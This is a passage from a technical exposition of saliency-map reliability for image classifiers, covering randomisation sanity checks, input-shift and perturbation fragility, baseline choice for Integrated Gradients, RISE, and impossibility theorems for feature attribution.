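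The label test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the labels and trained a network until its predictions matched more than 95% of them. Shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, we can learn nothing from it about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

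They compared each pair of maps with four measures:

- rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class;
- rank correlation of the signed values;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and is 1 for identical images;
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each map.

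To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with maps of random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero, so zero is the baseline for unrelated maps.

### Results by method

| Method | Weights randomised from the top | Network trained on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
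| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Object still visible, but signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Signs change, but the digit is still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change at any stage | Some change, but most of the digit stays positive |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change at any stage | Not discussed separately |

The clearest failure involves a hand X-ray from a contest to predict children's bone age. Adebayo and colleagues made one guided backpropagation map with a trained Inception v4 and another with the same architecture and completely random weights. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, and both outline the bones even though the second network was never trained.

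Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it looks in the table. On structural similarity, its curve for Inception v3 is at the top of the chart with those of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that fail. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing, so whether a method passes depends on which measure a person trusts and partly on how the maps look. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may raise their structural similarity whatever the network has learned.

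The two rank correlations give opposite results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. In the Inception v3 maps, the bird's shape stays visible through several stages of randomisation and the correlation of absolute values stays high, but the signed correlation disappears almost as soon as the top layers are randomised. Someone looking at a heat map without signs would not notice that evidence for and against the class had been reshuffled.

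Some later summaries omit these differences. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) list saliency maps among the interpretability methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. They write that, according to a 2020 paper, the outputs of "this method" barely changed when layers were set to random values. The 2018 results support that claim for guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, partly support it for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, and contradict it for the plain gradient, which is the original saliency map. Because the results vary so much between methods, the finding cannot support a conclusion about all saliency maps.

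### How an untrained network can outline an object

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the main cause is the multiplication by the image. Adebayo and colleagues isolated it by leaving out the network and multiplying one image by two different sets of random numbers. The structure of the image dominated both products, especially when much of the image was black. Four made-up pixels from a white digit on a black background show how this happens.

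| Pixel | Brightness | Trained gradient | Product | Random gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Edge of the stroke | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.08 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Stroke | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| Stroke | 1 | −0.4 | −0.40 | −0.8 | −0.80 |

The gradients have nothing in common, but both products are large on the stroke and zero on the background. The rank correlation between the two products is 0.8 when signs are ignored and 0.2 when they are included.

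Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor (x − x̄). Without it, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the original map was about half as high. The signed rank correlation was near zero in both versions. They advise making both maps and comparing them to see how much of what the maps show comes from the image alone.

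Without the factor, Integrated Gradients no longer satisfies completeness. In a linear model with a black baseline, a black pixel adds nothing to the score compared with the baseline, so a map that gives it zero is correct. The map therefore resembles the image partly because it correctly reports each pixel's contribution relative to the baseline. The resemblance becomes misleading when someone takes the visible outline of a digit as evidence that the network learned to recognise digits.

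The same test gave a different result on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. As soon as they randomised a layer, the maps from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the map adds up the attributions over that list. Positive and negative attributions largely cancel, so the map retains little of the input's own structure.

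Multiplication by the image is not the only source of outlines. Adebayo and colleagues show that a network with one convolutional filter produces them too. The filter has 3 by 3 weights w, and the network's output is the sum of its responses after a ReLU:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU( (w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ ).

Each pixel away from the border influences nine responses. A response passes its weight on to the gradient if its ReLU is active and passes on nothing otherwise. With a = 1 for an active ReLU and a = 0 for an inactive one, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

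∂l / ∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ a(i+k, j+m) × w(k, m), for k and m from −1 to 1.

The pixel's brightness does not appear in this formula. The gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs are active. In an area of even colour they are all active or all inactive, so every pixel there gets the same value. At an edge only some are active, so the value changes.

A one-dimensional example shows that a saliency map can mark an edge without any training. Suppose a long row of pixels has brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and a filter has the arbitrary weights 2, −4 and 1. The response is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1 in the dark part and 10 − 20 + 5 = −5 in the bright part, so the ReLUs are inactive in both. At the last dark pixel the response is 2 − 4 + 5 = 3, and at the first bright pixel it is 2 − 20 + 5 = −13. Only the ReLU at the last dark pixel is active, so the gradient is 2, −4 and 1 on the three pixels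 around the edge and zero everywhere else.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deep networks. The derivation alone can't explain which methods fail the randomisation tests, because the plain gradient also outlines edges in this small network but passes the tests in Inception v3. In a deep network, positive and negative signals from very many paths add up at each pixel, and if the network is untrained, the sum looks like noise.

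Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals at every layer. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 mathematical analysis of this rule by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which found that maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet do not change, under certain conditions, when the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The analysis also found that both methods seem to reconstruct part of the input image. A partial copy of the photograph would look sharp and show details such as whiskers in the right places.

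*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) gives a related explanation. It applies most directly to rules that pass back only positive contributions, such as one version of LRP's αβ-rule. Suppose each layer turns a signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b) on the way back. A signal that starts as (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). One that starts as (0, 1) becomes (1, 2), then (4, 5), then (13, 14). After three layers, the two signals have almost the same pattern, even though they started out completely different. The upper layers and the choice of class determine the starting signal, so in a deep network they hardly affect the final map.

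### Noise, layer order and the choice of task

Later researchers agreed that a map should depend on the model but criticised how the tests measured this. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between the results of two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on randomisation tests. But when Binder and colleagues covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and compared the drop in class probability with the maps, the same methods clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

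They trace part of the contradiction to structural similarity. For a patch of map A and the same patch of map B, they write the measure as

SSIM = (2μAμB + C₁) / (μA² + μB² + C₁) × (2σAB + C₂) / (σA² + σB² + C₂),

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, σAB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 makes the second factor about 0.5, while a covariance of zero makes it 0.005. A "method" that ignores the classifier and returns fresh random numbers has a covariance of zero and so gets a nearly perfect result. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues contains the same fact, since their noise maps scored about zero on all four measures.

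Gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so the plain gradient may pass the randomisation test because it depends on the weights, because it is noisy, or both. The similarity score cannot distinguish these explanations. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should not be used to rank methods.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising the upper layers first, because the untouched lower layers still limit which pixels can affect the output. Call the lower layers φ and the randomised upper layers g, so that the network computes g(φ(x)). If φ does not respond to a pixel, g cannot respond to it either, whether g is trained or random, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low value in both cases. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a VGG16 and randomised the rest with five seeds. In the LRP maps, the lake behind a fisherman and the grass of a golf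 course stayed unimportant throughout, while the outline of the fish and the golf ball stayed visible.

Networks with skip connections show this even more clearly. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores, and the map hardly changed. This is what we should expect from a faithful map if the randomisation had little effect on the model.

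Both points weaken the case against LRP more than the case against guided backpropagation. The argument about φ applies only while some trained layers remain, so it does not explain two indistinguishable X-ray maps when one network has no trained layers left. Good results with blurred patches do not prove that guided backpropagation is faithful either, because tests of this kind can rank even an edge detector near the top, as Tomsett and colleagues had found.

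Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the images and the task. An MNIST picture contains one digit and nothing else. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds mostly to the digit, because there is nothing else to respond to. Two correct maps would then look alike. In the language of causal inference the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learned and which images the experimenter tests. Their remedy is to average the difference between the trained and the random map over several tasks t that an image x could belong to:

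Λ(x) = Σₜ ( S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ) × P(T = t | X = x).

S is the map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The ordinary randomisation test uses only one task, a natural one.

They then built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. On a whole digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the added shape, if any, and a second to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

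They also pasted small photographs from two groups of classes side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet18 to name only the photograph from the first group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. The fine-tuned network's guided backpropagation map had positive values only on the espresso, while the maps of a random ResNet18 and of the network before fine-tuning had positive values on both photographs.

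So guided backpropagation depends on the model to some extent, and "independent of the model" is too strong. The evidence consists of example maps, mostly for simple tasks. It does not help a doctor whose X-rays look like the one in the bone-age example, because for such images the method still draws the same outline with or without training. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods, since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass their version of it.

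Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024). One version averages each map over slightly disturbed copies of the image before the comparison, which reduces the advantage that noisy maps have. The other randomises the whole network at once and, instead of using a similarity measure, checks how much more complex, or disordered, the map becomes. A method that returns pure noise doesn't score well on this version, because its maps are equally disordered before and after randomisation.

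Even with these repairs, passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is reliable. Suppose a faulty program computes the gradient map for "sheep" and labels it "cow". Randomising the weights changes this map as much as it changes the correct one, so the program passes even though its map is for the wrong class. A map must depend to some extent on the weights to explain what a network learned, but that dependence is far from sufficient. The ResNet-34 case also shows that a high similarity score does not prove that the dependence is missing.

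### Object detectors and transformers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests on three detectors, using guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. For 15 images, they scored by eye how the maps changed when all the weights were random, for instance whether a map came to look like the output of an edge detector or showed a regular pattern of artefacts. A higher score means greater sensitivity to the weights.

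| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. This happens with guided backpropagation because it changes the gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there guided backpropagation is identical to the plain gradient. With Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the structural similarity.

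The paper is inconsistent about what passed the tests. The researchers write in the discussion that all the methods pass the weight test, but in the conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. Yet they ran the label test only on SSD, using sonar images of rubbish on the seabed. In that test, the maps changed for every method, although for some objects only in strength and texture.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested the built-in maps of their Hindered Transformer. Randomising only the final classifier reduced the correlation with the original map to below 0.5, ignoring signs, and randomising more layers made little difference. They take this as a sign that the map shows what the model sees, but a randomisation test can't establish that. The result also doesn't carry over to ordinary vision transformers, because this model's map uses the classifier's weights directly.

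Attention rollout must fail one stage of the test because its formula leaves out the final classifier. Replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers makes the class scores meaningless but leaves the rollout map unchanged.

### RISE under randomised weights

RISE computes its map from the network's scores on masked images, so it has no backward rule whose output could be independent of the weights. The map changes when those scores change in a way that depends on the masks. If a trained and a random network produce similar maps, the two networks probably respond to the masks in similar ways, and both maps are then correct. For RISE, the randomisation test therefore compares two networks more than it checks the method.

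There are two exceptions, both due to how RISE makes its maps. One is the scatter that comes from dividing by the expected number of masks that show a pixel rather than the actual number. If an experimenter uses the same masks for both networks, this scatter leaves the same faint pattern in both maps, making them somewhat similar even if the networks have nothing in common. Drawing new masks for the second network, or dividing by the actual number, avoids this.

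The other exception is the black filler. The background of an MNIST image is already black, so masking it changes nothing, whatever the network has learned. The corrected RISE map is therefore confined to the digit for both trained and random networks, apart from some blurring by the coarse masks. Gradient × input maps are confined to the digit in much the same way. A grey filler would remove this particular resemblance between the trained and random networks' maps.

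Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) tested close relatives of RISE in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*. They trained a small convolutional network to detect crosses among other coloured shapes, reaching more than 99% accuracy, and then randomised all its weights. They made maps with six methods, three of which use only the scores of masked images, as RISE does: LIME, PartitionExplainer (which approximates Shapley values for groups of pixels) and their own h-Shap. With the randomised network, the maps from all six methods lost their structure. The evidence is a few example images without similarity scores, and RISE was not among the six, but the result matches the prediction above.

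Passing a randomisation test is little evidence that RISE explains a decision well. RISE would very probably pass for both of the three-cell classifiers that share one corrected map, the one that needs both A and B and the one that needs only A or B, but the map still couldn't distinguish them. If the cow map disappeared in a ResNet50 with random weights, that would confirm that the highlight on the black sheep comes from training, but it wouldn't show which feature of the sheep the network learned to use.

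## Unstable maps and theorems on what a map cannot tell

Randomisation tests check whether a map changes when the classifier does. A map can also have the opposite fault, changing while the classifier behaves exactly as before. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) builds a test for this fault from a short piece of algebra.

### Shifting the input

Suppose a unit in the first layer computes z = w·x + b. Now add a constant m to every image and change the unit's own constant to b − w·m. The unit then computes

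w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + w·m + b − w·m = w·x + b.

The two w·m terms cancel, so the unit's activation and everything in the later layers stay the same. The two networks have the same weights, scores and gradients. Only the numbers used to record the image differ, as when someone records a temperature in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius.

Kindermans and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits with a three-layer network, with 1,024 units per layer, that reached 98.3% accuracy. One version of the network received black as 0 and white as 1, and the other received black as −1 and white as 0. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions. Gradient × input gave different maps, for a reason that an example with two made-up pixels shows.

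| Pixel | Gradient | Value, first version | Product | Value, second version | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Stroke | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The first map highlights the digit and the second highlights everything around it. LRP maps also changed, as did Integrated Gradients maps with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients maps stayed the same when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value shifts with the encoding. But when the added constant was a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, the map changed with this baseline too, and the checkerboard appeared in it.

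For Integrated Gradients, the fault comes from how people specify the baseline. If the experimenter adds m to the baseline as well as to the image, the difference x − x̄ and all the gradients along the path stay the same, so the map does too. In the second version of the MNIST test, a baseline of zeros is a white image, so the map compares the digit with white instead of black. Each map is correct for its baseline. Gradient × input has no baseline to adjust, so its map depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

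RISE, which the experiment did not include, would have the same problem because its filler value of zero means black in the first version and white in the second. Software can avoid this by defining the filler as a colour instead of the number zero.

### Small changes to the photograph

Maps can also change a great deal when the photograph changes only slightly. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. But on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterward, whether the map came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT.

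Even so, a good part of the ranking survived, since two unrelated rankings of about 50,000 pixels would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. The paper's appendix also reports that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. The differences should worry anyone who relies on individual pixels, but someone checking which object a heat map highlights may not notice them. Deliberate manipulation can change a map much more. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that barely visible changes to an image can produce any map the manipulator chooses while the class scores stay nearly the same.

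Ghorbani and colleagues explain the instability with second derivatives. A gradient map consists of slopes, and a small change δ to the image alters those slopes by approximately Hδ. Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how fast each pixel's slope changes as each other pixel changes. In a linear model H is zero, so the map is the same for every image. For a score S = g(w·x), which is one weighted sum followed by a curve g, the relative change in the slope of pixel i is

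(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

This can be large for an image with many pixels, because w·δ adds up many tiny contributions. But the right-hand side does not depend on i, so all slopes grow or shrink by the same factor and the ranking of the pixels does not change. The ranking can change only in a network that combines several different weighted sums.

A simple case is a network that outputs the brightness of the brighter of two cells. It can compute this score, S = max(x₁, x₂), as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The following table compares two nearly identical images, with black as the baseline and on-off masks for RISE.

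| Brightness of the cells | Score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.51 | 1, 0 | 0.51, 0 | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.505 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.51 | 0, 1 | 0, 0.51 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.505, 0.51 |

Changing each cell by 0.01 moves all the importance from one cell to the other in the two gradient-based maps, but it hardly changes the maps made by hiding cells.

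Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. The images with a score of exactly 0.51 form two straight lines that meet at a corner. A gradient is always perpendicular to such a line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. In a real ReLU network, the images with a given score form a surface with a great many kinks of this kind. To get a bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a rounded version, softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which comes closer to a ReLU as β grows. For two nearby images p and q with the same score, they prove that

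‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λmax| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q).

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λmax is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, and C depends on the network's weights. d(p, q) is the distance between p and q along the surface. If the surface bends back and forth, two images that look alike can be far apart by this measure.

The bound suggests making the map with a low β, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that a value of about 1 worked well. In the two-cell example, the slope for the first cell becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂))). When x₁ − x₂ is 0.01, this slope is 0.99995 for β = 1,000 but 0.5025 for β = 1, so the smoothed map divides the importance almost equally in both images. SmoothGrad made the maps about as robust, but it needs 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one. However, the smoothed map explains a network with rounded ReLUs, not the network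 that classified the photograph.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out in the maps' defense that each gradient map gives the correct slopes at its own image, and that the maps differ because the network's behavior changes abruptly between the two images, as in the two-cell example. But someone who wants to know which part of a photograph supports the class means the photograph as a person sees it, and a map that changes completely when the photograph has not visibly changed doesn't show them that.

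Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) point out that early research on stability concentrated on gradient-based maps. Their paper, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studies methods that remove parts of the input. RISE is one such method. Every value in its exact map is an average of the scores of masked images, so if none of those scores changes by more than 0.01, no value in the map does either. Gradient-based maps have no such guarantee, because a gradient can change sharply while the score barely changes.

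The guarantee for RISE is sometimes too weak to be useful. In one RISE map from Hatakeyama and colleagues, the values spanned less than 0.01, so a change of that size could alter the ranking of all its pixels. The guarantee also requires the classifier's scores to be stable on half-hidden photographs, and they may be less stable on those than on complete ones.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a pixel's attribution. Suppose the class score equals the brightness of one pixel, which is 0.4. The pixel's attribution is 0.4 with a black baseline and 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 with a white one. The pixel counts for the class in the first map and against it in the second, yet both maps satisfy completeness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) links the choice of baseline to the broader problem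 of what it means for a feature to be missing.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that the path matters as well as the baseline. A straight path from a black image starts with images unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. A path from a blurred copy of the input stays closer to real photographs. The baseline can also be a photograph of another class, which makes the map a contrastive explanation. If the baseline is a picture of a cow, the attributions for "sheep" account for the difference in sheep score between the input and the cow picture.

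Two recent papers measured how much the baseline matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18. It scored each method by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better.

| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Guided Integrated Gradients | Spectral Integrated Gradients |
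|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Plain Integrated Gradients nearly doubles its score when the baseline changes from zeros to a blurred copy of the image, overtaking the guided version, which had been well ahead. A comparison that uses a single baseline may therefore reflect the choice of baseline as much as the methods.

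*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found smaller effects across twelve baselines, using its own variant of the method. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, the deletion scores for five single-colour baselines were between 0.536 and 0.539. A baseline made by shuffling blocks of the image did worse, at 0.659. The paper concludes that the effects depend on the network and follow no general pattern. But similar average scores do not show that the maps are similar.

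### Different classifiers with the same map

Stability would not be enough to make a map informative about how a classifier combines its evidence. The three-cell image shows why. The first classifier gives it a score of 0.8 if A and B are both visible and 0.2 otherwise. Now take a second classifier with the score

0.05 + 0.3A + 0.3B,

where A and B are 1 if the cell is visible and 0 if it is hidden. When A is visible, B is visible half the time, so the average score is 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.5, and B gets the same value. When C is visible, the average is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.35. The RISE map is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.35, exactly as for the first classifier. Yet the first classifier needs both parts together, while the second counts each part separately.

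| Visible cells (C has no effect) | First classifier | Second classifier | Third classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| A only | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1 |

The third classifier has the same RISE map too, although showing A or B alone lowers its score from 0.4 to 0. All three are cases of one formula:

0.05 + 0.3A + 0.3B + k(2A − 1)(2B − 1),

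with k = 0.15, 0 and 0.35 respectively. The last term averages to zero whenever one cell is fixed and the other is visible half the time, so it never affects a RISE value. Any k from −0.05 to 0.35 keeps the scores between 0 and 1, which gives infinitely many classifiers with one map.

All three classifiers also have the same Shapley values (0.3, 0.3 and 0). An equally weighted LIME fit gives the same weights, and the second classifier is the linear model that LIME fits to the first. Sliding-window occlusion distinguishes the classifiers, giving A and B 0.6 each for the first, 0.3 each for the second and 1 each for the third. But that difference disappears if the software rescales each map for display.

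Suppose A is the black sheep's head and B is its legs. Covering the head would remove all the evidence for "cow" from the first classifier but only half of it from the second, so the difference matters for predicting what the classifier will do with a partly hidden animal. RISE records scores that would distinguish the two classifiers, since some of its masks show the head without the legs, but averaging the scores discards this information. With 49 cells, the map reduces about 560 trillion possible scores to 49 numbers.

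These classifiers give different scores, so further runs can distinguish them. But no number of runs can distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps. For example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) both give the brightness of the brighter cell, but the first network has a unit that is active only when cell 1 is brighter, and the second has one that is active only when cell 2 is brighter.

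RISE gives two networks the same map, apart from sampling noise, if they give identical scores for every image, because the formula that Petsiuk and colleagues use contains only the masks and the scores of the masked images. More masks or a finer grid would not change this. The same argument applies to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, and to the deletion and insertion tests that people use to check the maps. Plain gradient maps would also be the same, even if the networks had different weights, because equal functions have equal gradients. Kindermans and colleagues write that gradient maps would differ between such networks, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of the gradient itself.

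Even if two networks from separate training runs never compute exactly the same function, a difference between their maps shows only that their scores differ, not which internal steps caused the difference. If the scores always agree, the internal steps don't matter for predicting the network's output, but they do matter to someone who wants to repair the network or train it further. Both change the weights, and networks that agree now may respond differently to those changes.

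### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about methods with two properties, both defined for a model f, an image x and a baseline. The baseline can be a single image or a random draw X from a collection.

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where the average E[f(X)] takes the place of the output on a single baseline image.
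- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each feature j gets the attribution it would get if fⱼ were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. When a model's features do not interact, its output is a sum of functions fⱼ(xⱼ), one for each feature, and the two properties together determine the attributions. Feature j gets fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

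Bilodeau and colleagues then imagine a person who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed by up to δ. They treat this as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature and the alternative that it falls. The person can use any rule, including a random one, to decide between them from the attributions. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases, specificity over all models that fit the null hypothesis and sensitivity over all models that fit the alternative.

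A perfect rule would have a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives 0 and 1. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

So in the worst case, no rule does better than guessing. The theorem requires that the baseline include values of the feature outside the range under study, and that the class of models be rich enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

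One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. The baseline is 0, the present value is 1, δ is 0.2, and straight lines connect the points in this table.

| Value of the feature | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the rising model | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Output of the falling model | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Near the present value, one model rises and the other falls. But both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the present value, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. Suppose the person's rule rejects "rising" with probability r when the attribution is 1. The rising model then limits the specificity to 1 − r, and the falling model limits the sensitivity to r, which gives the inequality. The full proof extends this to any two behaviours. It keeps the function unchanged near x and changes it further away until the attribution has the desired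 value, and linearity allows this for one feature at a time.

A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, or a zero attribution that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The attributions alone do not justify that conclusion. The theorem also applies to groups of features, provided that the behaviours in question are sums over the features in the group, so using patches instead of pixels does not avoid it.

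RISE has neither property, so the theorem does not cover it. For the second three-cell classifier, the RISE values add up to 1.35, while the score rises by only 0.6 from the fully hidden image to the full one. RISE also gives A a value of 0.5, although A enters the model only through the term 0.3A, which would get 0.3 on its own. This is no reason to trust RISE more, because with on-off masks and a black filler it gives the rising and falling models the same map. It tests the feature only at 0 and at its present value, where the two models agree. The partly transparent edges of real RISE masks would add some values in between. Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE among several methods that have done better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on many tasks but whose reliability nobody has established mathematically.

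The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it either. For a small enough change, it correctly shows whether the output responds. In the example, the slopes at 1 are +1 and −1, which distinguishes the two models. How small the change must be depends on the model. For the brighter-of-two-cells network at 0.51 and 0.50, the gradient for the second cell is zero, but brightening that cell by more than 0.01 changes the output.

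### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem sets a demanding standard because it considers the worst case. Someone who knows nothing else about a network cannot rule out the falling model, but training may seldom produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages. For models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x with a random a, they state that the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. Their proof drops a term and holds only if the baseline values average zero. For n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, which meets the result's stated condition, the signs differ only about 2% of the time, because a baseline that close to the input makes the attribution behave much like a gradient.

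The experiments are a better guide to ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets: five tables, such as credit applications, and three image collections (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict which direction of change would increase the output and which features had an unusually large effect.

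SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The result for images is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it appears. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested only ten per image. Few people use a map to find out what happens if one pixel becomes 10% brighter. Such a change has a tiny effect, and smaller changes sometimes did not change the output at all because of the computer's limited precision. SHAP was at a particular disadvantage because the software hid pixels in blocks to save computation, while the test concerned single pixels. The experiment supports the claim that maps do not predict the effects of single pixels, but it does not show how well they predict the effect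 of covering a whole object, such as a sheep.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out. They prove a guarantee for this approach if the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the input. To detect whether a feature can move the output by at least ε within a range δ, they try n random values of the feature. The method never raises a false alarm, and they give its sensitivity as

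1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs, more than RISE needs for a complete map.

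Most people do not need a guarantee that covers every possible combination of pixel values. To find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark, they can remove the watermark from a set of images and compare the scores, which takes one extra run per image. They can test the black sheep the same way, by repainting it white. These tests require a guess about what matters, and a map can be a reasonable source of guesses even if it can't confirm them.

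### Correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a recent preprint by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), makes the broader claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. "Stable" means that retraining the model with a different random seed does not change the ranking. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features without ties, not that the attributions add up to a particular total.

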